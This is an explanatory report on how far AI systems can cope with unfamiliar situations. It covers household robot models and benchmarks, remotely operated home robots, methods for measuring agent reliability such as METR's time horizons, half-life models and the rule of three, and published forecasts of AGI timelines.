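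π0.5 has no separate path planner or collision detector. Whatever keeps the robot from knocking over the glass has to come from training.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

Factory engineers can put each part in the same place every time, choose a gripper to fit it and fence the robot off from workers, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may have to work out which drawer holds the cutlery or which object on the counter is the drying rack.

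Handling objects causes further problems. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot may regain its grip on a slipping object but end up holding it at the wrong angle to put it down properly. A robot may also need to act differently in situations that look alike. For example, a closed fridge looks much the same before and after the robot has put the food away.

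As with software agents on long runs, mistakes add up over a long chore unless the robot can recover. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) found that a single failed grasp ended many of their robot's attempts. The human demonstrations it learned from contained almost no recoveries.

### Three real homes and 104 training locations

Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. That data made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks, and images and text from the web.

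Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, with ten trials for each task in each home. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%. The researchers report consistent success in every home, on tasks that often lasted two to five minutes.

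A second experiment measured how the variety of training locations affected performance. The team trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and gave each version the same number of distinct examples. They tested these versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one whose training had included the test rooms, so unfamiliarity with the rooms made little difference to its performance on these tasks.

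Data from sources other than mobile robots mattered even more. A model trained only on mobile-robot data did much worse, even when that data came from the test rooms. Breadth helped more than having seen the room, which is good evidence that broader training will be enough.

But the robots had practised these kinds of chores, so the homes were more a distribution shift than a novelty. The robots also improved faster with familiar categories of object than with unfamiliar ones. Leaving out the web data hurt performance especially with unfamiliar objects, which suggests that the model recognised many of them from pictures in that data. Lehman and colleagues would call that interpolation.

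#### Newer models on real robots

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* compares π0.5 with a 2026 rival, A²-WLA, on 12 tabletop tasks such as storing a USB drive and tidying a bookshelf. With 20 trials per task, A²-WLA succeeded in 57.9% of trials and π0.5 in 26.7%. An early version of A²-WLA succeeded in 39.6%. Its developers raised this in steps by training it to predict how the scene would change, giving it six past frames instead of two, and improving its initial training.

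These figures are not comparable with the results from the three homes. The developers trained a separate model for each task on 200 examples and counted only complete successes. The test is therefore a better measure of skill at a known job than of ability to cope with a new place.

The same team also studied how a robot recovered from failures while making filter coffee. At one step with the filter, the robot recovered in 14 of 100 trials when it just tried again, and in 94 when an added component took account of what had just happened. At another step, the figure rose from 8 to 82. Software agents also failed many tasks by repeating an approach that had not worked, so robots and software agents seem to share this weakness.

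How often a person has to step in would be a more practical measure than the success rate, but it is much harder to find. Judging roughly from the success rate, someone would have had to finish or redo about 42% of A²-WLA's tabletop trials.

### The BEHAVIOR benchmark

BEHAVIOR is a yearly contest in which a simulated robot does complete household chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The 2026 edition has 100 tasks in seven virtual homes and 20,000 human demonstrations, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge. The robot receives camera images, depth measurements and the positions of its own joints. Its time limit is 1.5 times the human demonstrators' average, down from 2 times in 2025.

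The Q-score gives partial credit, so a robot that meets four of a task's five goal conditions gets 0.8 for that attempt, but the attempt does not count as a full success. The 2025 results come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second in 2026.

| Entry | Tasks | Test cases | Full success | Q-score |
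|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | Hidden | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2026 second place | 100 | Hidden | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 ninth place | 100 | Public | 27.3% | 0.446 |
| A²-MEAS (2026) | 100 | Public | 45.4% | 0.641 |
| A²-MEAS with a smaller coordinating model | 100 | Hidden | 32.1% | 0.498 |

This is fast progress for one year, though the two editions used different sets of tasks. The results of Larchenko's team, which won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, allow a closer comparison. On the 50 tasks common to both years, its learned model's score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 despite the shorter time limit.

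The runner-up built on a world action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements. This is related to the approach LeCun recommends, but it reconstructs images, which he would rather leave out. The runner-up's team did not test how much each part of the system contributed, so the result does not show that prediction was the reason it did well.

A²-MEAS, which adds a supervising language model to A²-WLA, did much worse on hidden cases than on public ones. Its developers note that a memory limit forced them to use a smaller supervisor. But A²-WLA without a supervisor also fell, from 40.6% to 31.0%. The developers had chosen a model and settings for each task in the public test, so they may have fitted their choices to the public cases. The runner-up scored 40.9% in its own tests and 41.2% on the hidden cases.

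Success also varied greatly between similar chores. A²-MEAS made popcorn and cooked hot dogs in all ten public attempts, cooked bacon in two and never made a pizza. When storing food, it met 84% of the goal conditions on average but finished the job only once.

Even the hidden cases are probably not new homes. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the previous winner's report, says that the 2025 test changed the positions of the objects and the robot's starting position, but drew both from the same distribution as the training data. The 2026 contest again supplied 200 demonstrations of every task. BEHAVIOR therefore measures long chores well, but it gives weaker evidence about unfamiliar places than the three real homes do.

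### Language models at the controls

The most direct test of whether progress on computer tasks carries over to robots is to have a language model control one. Larchenko and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks. Astra received an image, measured positions from the depth camera and sent a goal, such as where to put the gripper, to ordinary control software, which moved the joints.

Astra practised on training versions of each task. It could save the scene before a difficult step, try the step, compare its movements with a human demonstration and start again. Its network did not change, but it kept its notes and session record. When the team moved it to a new layout, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded.

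Across the 14 tasks, Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's learned model. The comparison favours Astra because the team chose tasks on which the learned model was weak. But He and colleagues cite another team whose Astra system attempted each of the 100 tasks once and completed 37%, not far behind the specialised robot models. Much of what Astra learned from text and images evidently helps it plan physical work.

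Astra is not yet fast enough for a real home. The simulation stopped whenever Astra was thinking, but a real pan of hot oil would have kept heating. A typical attempt took about 17 times as long as the events it simulated and cost tens of dollars.

Using Astra only as an emergency helper was less successful. A second language model monitored the learned model and called Astra when the learned model got stuck. Larchenko and colleagues found no gain they could attribute to this help. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, the combined system scored zero in all eight attempts, because control went back to the learned model, which could not do the precise step. This is a warning for the engineering view, since calling for help achieves little if the robot cannot carry on afterwards.

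Other combinations have done better. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 by itself completed 7 of 100 attempts at five BEHAVIOR tasks, while a system that coordinated learned skills completed 37.

### What home robots on sale do alone

NEO, from the company 1X, is one of the first humanoid robots on sale for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of 2026 and that people would operate it remotely at first.

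Accounts differ on what 1X's Neo robot can do on its own. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* says it will be able to do a number of common chores when it arrives. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says it can open a door but probably can't manage anything that takes longer than 30 seconds. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* says 1X has blocked all cooking at first.

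For other jobs, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. The employee sees through the robot's cameras, though the owner can mark rooms as off limits and 1X promises to blur people. The sessions also provide training data. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said NEO will do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first.

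NEO's remote operators control the robot to do the chore, whereas Waymo's remote staff advise a car that keeps driving itself. A NEO session can start only after the owner has scheduled it and approved the operator's access. This arrangement suits a chore the robot has never learned, but it is a poor fallback when something unexpected happens during a chore, such as a glass breaking in the dishwasher.

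Remote operation also takes a lot of labour. If 1,000 robots each needed an hour of it a day, 1X would need 125 operators working eight-hour shifts. Operator hours per robot would be a better measure of NEO's autonomy than any list of chores.

### The dispute over touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's methods lack the touch data robots need for dexterity. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands for at least a decade.

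The training data give his argument some support. π0.5 receives camera images and joint positions, but no readings from skin or fingertips. The web has an enormous amount of text and video to learn from, but a video of someone washing a wine glass does not record how hard they held it, and more videos of the same kind would not add that measurement.

When The Wall Street Journal tested the robot NEO in October 2025, a person controlled it for every task. Smartmania describes an early press trial, apparently the same one, in which NEO took two minutes to fold one garment and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The operator presumably knew how to do both, so the difficulty probably lay in the body, the controls or the lack of feeling in the hands, and a more intelligent model would not fix those.

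Results from robot model developers suggest that a robot can often infer contact from what it sees. If a cup moves with the hand and the fingers have stopped before closing completely, the robot is probably holding it. Astra had only this kind of evidence in BEHAVIOR and still did fairly well. A²-MEAS attached a camera to a tripod in six of ten simulated attempts, a task on which Larchenko's learned model scored zero. Precise work therefore improved without touch data, at least in simulation.

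But simulated contact only approximates real contact, and BEHAVIOR scores whether the goal conditions are met without measuring how hard the robot squeezed. A clumsy grip is also good enough for dishes and laundry. Sight helps much less when the robot's hand hides the object or the robot has to feel for something at the bottom of a bag.

Robot makers have also begun to add touch sensing. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands for NEO that have tactile sensors and control their force. If these sensors work well, sessions in which people operate the robot remotely could produce some of the touch data that Brooks says is missing. The recordings will be less useful for training if the operators cannot feel what the hand touches, because they will then guide it mostly by sight.

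A fair test would be to train the same model on the same robot with and without touch readings, then have it handle thin glasses, fasten buttons and find objects by feel in homes it has not seen. If touch produced a large gain that more video could not match, Brooks would be right that touch data is what is missing, though he could still be wrong about how long it will take to collect. If the version without touch caught up as its developers added training homes, as π0.5 did with dishes and laundry, his argument would be much weaker.

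Existing tests cover parts of this. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a simulated test in which language models practise each of ten tasks five times, then work in new rooms with different lighting, keeping only their notes and code. The test can show whether a skill carries over to a new room, but settling a dispute about touch requires physical robot hands and breakable objects.

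## How reliability is measured, and what testing cannot show

Most of the results so far are average success rates, and a rate high enough to win a robotics contest may be far too low for a home. A robot that clears the table nine evenings in ten still fails about three times a month. The owner of an unsupervised system needs to know how rarely it fails, and a record of succeeding half the time is poor evidence of that.

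### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent must get every one right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

An agent that finishes this task half the time already gets 99.3% of its steps right. To finish it 99% of the time, the agent needs to get 99.99% right, with about 69 times fewer errors.

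These figures treat every error as final. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, r the share of errors the agent notices and undoes, and n the number of steps. Then:

success rate = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e) and catches and corrects 90% of its errors (r), it completes 100 steps 90% of the time. Catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Agents have become better at recovering from errors. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 model with those of a later model, and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more and repeated failed actions less.

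An unexpected event can raise an agent's error rate and lower the share of errors it catches. If the agent errs on 5% of steps and catches only a fifth of its errors, it completes the task less than 2% of the time.

### METR's time horizon

The steps in real work are hard to count, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone.

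METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR times professionals doing the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

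Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

success rate on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p:

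horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. METR therefore reads the 80% horizon off a curve fitted to tasks of every length, rather than measuring it separately. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that getting better at very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.

### What a constant failure rate implies

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the 50% horizon is then a half-life:

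success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting the success rate to p and taking logarithms gives:

t/h = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The length of task an agent can complete 80% of the time is 0.322 times its 50% horizon, and for 99% it is 0.0145 times. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would therefore complete tasks of 3 hours 13 minutes 80% of the time, but tasks of only about 9 minutes 99% of the time.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of smaller ones and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

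The table compares some of METR's measurements with the 80% horizon that a constant failure rate would predict.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5 h 09 min |

All three models have shorter 80% horizons than a constant failure rate predicts, so they fail short tasks more often than their half-lives suggest. Opus 4.5 has the widest gap, but its figures are also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, and METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min ran from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. In March 2026, METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had exaggerated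 the gap by raising the 50% horizons of strong models and lowering 80% horizons generally.

### Why agents fail short tasks

One possible explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) compares agents with large animals, which probably live long lives in spite of their many cells because they evolved better ways to correct errors. He fitted a curve with an extra number, k:

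success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls over time. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for people was 0.37. These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With k at 0.6, an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, rather than the 25% that a constant rate predicts. But the agent with a 10-hour horizon would then reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute.

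However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. It completes 1.6% of the hard one-hour tasks and 96% of the easy ones, for an average of 49%. On two-hour tasks, the average is 46%, although a single half-life would predict about 24%. The failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

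*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve cannot distinguish these explanations, and is even compatible with a failure rate that rises during a task. Zhao looks instead at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. This gives no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older data, it gives evidence against a falling rate, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao says the data cannot verify the assumptions behind these conclusions. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so other statisticians should check it.

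There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if the runs had been independent.

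Part of the gap also comes from METR's choice of curve, which assumes that success on very short tasks is almost certain. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the fitted 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes.

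Other reasonable curves make the 80% horizons of recent models up to twice as long. But Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much difficulty varies between tasks.

The 99% horizon is even less certain. Ord reports that two curves fit the data almost equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

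### Messier tasks and newer measurements

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks and seemed to struggle where they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves. METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

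Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A long horizon therefore mostly indicates competence in orderly conditions. Unlike AGNI, it does not measure how much a model's success rate falls when the environment of a familiar task changes.

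The suite is also too easy for newer models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated, although it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, and its public chart ends with Mythos Preview in May.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis in October changed what some of the existing figures mean, without adding longer tasks. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They doubt that anyone can easily extend the suite beyond its current limit of about 30 hours, and see no reason to assume that longer tasks would follow the same pattern.

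### The rule of three

Developers can also estimate reliability by counting failures. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so:

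p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a developer needs 3 million trials without a failure.

Repeating the same tasks adds less evidence of reliability than the number of runs suggests. Suppose an agent passes 40 different tasks eight times each. Counting all 320 runs as independent would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.9%. But if runs of the same task nearly always give the same result, the developer has little more evidence than 40 single runs would provide, and the agent could still fail up to 7.5% of new tasks.

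Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more often, a company would need this many miles without a death:

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

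A large fleet can now reach such totals. If Waymo's half a million weekly trips average five miles, its cars cover 275 million miles in about two years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo's comparison of injury crashes needs far fewer miles.

### When a clean record stops counting

The rule of three assumes that future situations resemble the tested ones. If a car crosses 30,000 junctions without a mistake, the rule bounds its failure rate at 0.01%. Suppose the city then installs a new kind of signal at 1% of junctions, and the car misreads it half the time. The failure rate is now 0.5%, or 50 times the bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly. Ten times as much testing before the change would have reduced the bound without preventing these failures.

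Miles are also a poor measure of exposure to events that affect a whole fleet. A thousand cars driving for two years in one city experience only two years of that city's blackouts and storms. If no citywide failure occurs in that time, the rule of three allows for as many as 1.5 a year, no matter how many cars are on the streets.

The rule also assumes that the software stays the same. An update can introduce a fault the old version didn't have, so strictly speaking the mileage count restarts with each update. If Waymo's fleet covers 2.5 million miles a week and the company updates its software monthly, each version drives about 11 million miles, 4% of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

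Developers can reasonably argue that an update leaves most of a car's behaviour unchanged, and they can replay old situations in a simulator to check. Miles driven before the update then still provide some evidence, but engineers have to judge how much because the formula can't determine it.

### Failure targets in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. By the statistical rule of three, confirming this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop.

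Human drivers fall far short of this target. At an average of 30 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3 million hours, or about 300 times the target rate. An agent that fails one in a hundred hour-long tasks fails 10 million times as often as the aviation target allows, though most of its failures are presumably not catastrophic. Aviation regulators assess the likelihood of a failure and its severity separately, while a single success rate mixes the two.

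Since nobody can test for 3 billion hours, engineers have to rely partly on a system's design. One method is to install a backup. If two parts fail independently, each once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours.

This works much less well with two copies of the same AI model, since they are likely to fail the same tasks. A different model or a simple mechanical brake would make a better backup. Aviation regulators also require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Agents built on language models usually do not, as the Princeton team's consistency scores show.

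### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driver-assistance software, calls the slow route to high reliability a "march of nines". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration working 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that the software gained two or three nines during his five years at Tesla.

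Ord's half-life model gives a similar result. At high success rates, each extra nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes the horizon ten times shorter, so the 50% horizon must double about 3.3 times to compensate. With Hamilton's k of 0.6, each nine requires about 5.5 doublings. If horizons double at a steady pace, each nine takes as long as the one before, but nobody knows which figure is right.

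A common reply is that much useful work doesn't require very high reliability. METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where reliability is critical and people can't easily check the result. On other tasks, an agent that often fails can still save time. Suppose it does an hour-long task correctly half the time, and a person needs 5 minutes to check the work and an hour to redo it after a failure. The person then spends an average of 35 minutes per task instead of 60.

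Retrying can also help, but less than it would if attempts were independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once 97% of the time. GPT-5, however, failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts would not have raised its success rate there above about two-thirds.

The reply also depends on noticing failures before they do damage. If the person in the earlier example misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes 10 hours to fix, the average time rises to 62 minutes. Doing the work without the agent would then have been slightly quicker.

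## The dates informed observers give

In October 2025, Karpathy said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take another decade, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* AGI usually means an AI that can do most of the mental work people do, though forecasters' definitions differ and some forecasters give none. In December, Karpathy tried some new coding agents and called them a "powerful alien tool". That remark was about programming, so it doesn't show whether he has changed his date for AGI.

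The forecasts below are about jobs, tests and products that involve different amounts of novelty, not about coping with the unexpected as such.

### Who expects what

The earliest dates are for AI that does AI research, and they come mostly from the AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the median at mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

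They made a much larger change on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecast implies an earlier date for the automated coder too, since AI research includes a lot of coding. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

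For desk work in general, the dates range from next year to the middle of the century. Lifland's team gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. To count as AGI in this survey, an AI has to:

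- be commercially available
- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks
- cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. People often quote 2050 without mentioning this condition. A forecaster with exactly these numbers would put the overall chance at 50% by about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

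AI Impacts asked AI researchers a broader question, about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median date of 2042. The survey dates from December 2024 but was published only in September 2026. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

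Brooks gives most of the dates for physical work. In 2018 he predicted the earliest dates for several kinds of robot and driverless taxi, and he reviews those predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). His forecast about robot hands, which runs to 2036, also appears in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*.

The vaguest forecast is just "AGI 2027", in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the forecast comes without a definition and asks how anyone will grade it a year from now.

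| Forecaster | Stated | Event | Date | Is coping with the unexpected included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Only as far as coding requires it |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Only as far as AI research requires it |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | By implication, for desk work |
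| OpenAI, in Help Net Security | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | Unclear |
| Benaich, in Lee | October 2026 | AGI | 2027 | No definition |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | 2028 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2030 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, for non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Partly |
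| Karpathy, in Twyman | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | Unclear |
| AI researchers, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | By implication |
| AI researchers, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | By implication |
| Brooks | 2018, reviewed 2026 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | No, remote staff may help |
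| Brooks | 2018, reviewed 2026 | Robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2030 (expensive) or 2035 (affordable) | Yes, for clutter and odd layouts |
| Brooks | 2025 | Robot hands approach human dexterity | After 2036 | No |

An AI could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI and still fail at the strangest tenth of the tasks in every job, which may be the tasks that matter most to someone who wants to leave a system unsupervised.

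### Why the dates are so far apart

Wording alone can move a date by decades. AI Impacts got 2042 when it asked about machines doing every task and 2098 when it asked about every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports dates of 2047 and 2116 from the previous survey. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the answers differ so much. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of a particular nurse or electrician having a difficult day, but nobody has shown this.

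Other gaps come from real differences between the events.

Lifland's team forecasts work done on a screen, such as research and office work, while Brooks forecasts physical work by robot hands, self-driving cars and robots in homes. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, Brooks could still be right about robot hands in 2036, unless that AI also sped up the building of robots and the collection of data on touch.

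**First demonstration or wide use.** Brooks dates the first demonstration of an ability separately from its wide use, and the two can be nine years apart. For a robot that can get around almost any US home, his earliest dates were 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one.

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary places in a major US city before 2032. By the start of 2025, he thought Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like that, but he does not consider it driverless because remote staff still advise the cars. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open. Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic if such help is allowed; otherwise, the event has not happened yet. He expects that whether driverless taxis make money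 will depend on how often people have to intervene.

The median expert's date of 2030 is for agents that succeed 80% of the time. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent needs a time horizon about 22 times longer to do the same tasks with 99% success. That takes 4.5 doublings, or a year and a half if horizons double every four months. With Hamilton's falling failure rate, it takes about two and a half years. Neither estimate accounts for unannounced changes in the environment.

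#### Two forecasters on the same question

In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 for the automated coder, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for AGI. These dates are about 22 years apart, but they aren't directly comparable, because the expert's forecast covers all jobs rather than one and adds conditions about price and availability.

The panel also answered a question that is much closer to Kokotajlo's. It asked when an AI would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours. This involves no physical work, no help from a person and no wide use. The expert's median was 2030. Kokotajlo's estimate that horizons double every four months implies a date as well. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so:

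doublings needed = log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4

At four months each, this takes just under ten months and gives a date in February 2027. The gap shrinks from 22 years to between three and four, and the median superforecaster's date, 2028, is only a year or two from Kokotajlo's.

Most of the disagreement returns if both groups forecast when AI could automate all desk work. Lifland's team thinks AI may well be able to do this before 2028, whereas the median expert gives 2050 for a fairly similar milestone. The two groups therefore disagree less about the next few models than about what happens afterwards.

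The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research, so that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. In April, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of about one year of work. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that is 10.4 doublings from 1.5 hours. At a steady four months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon around autumn 2029. His median was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, and the difference seems to depend on acceleration. In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that people strongly disagree about this acceleration, and that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

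Their main evidence in November was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Zvi notes in the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic withheld the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't judge the part of the report most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

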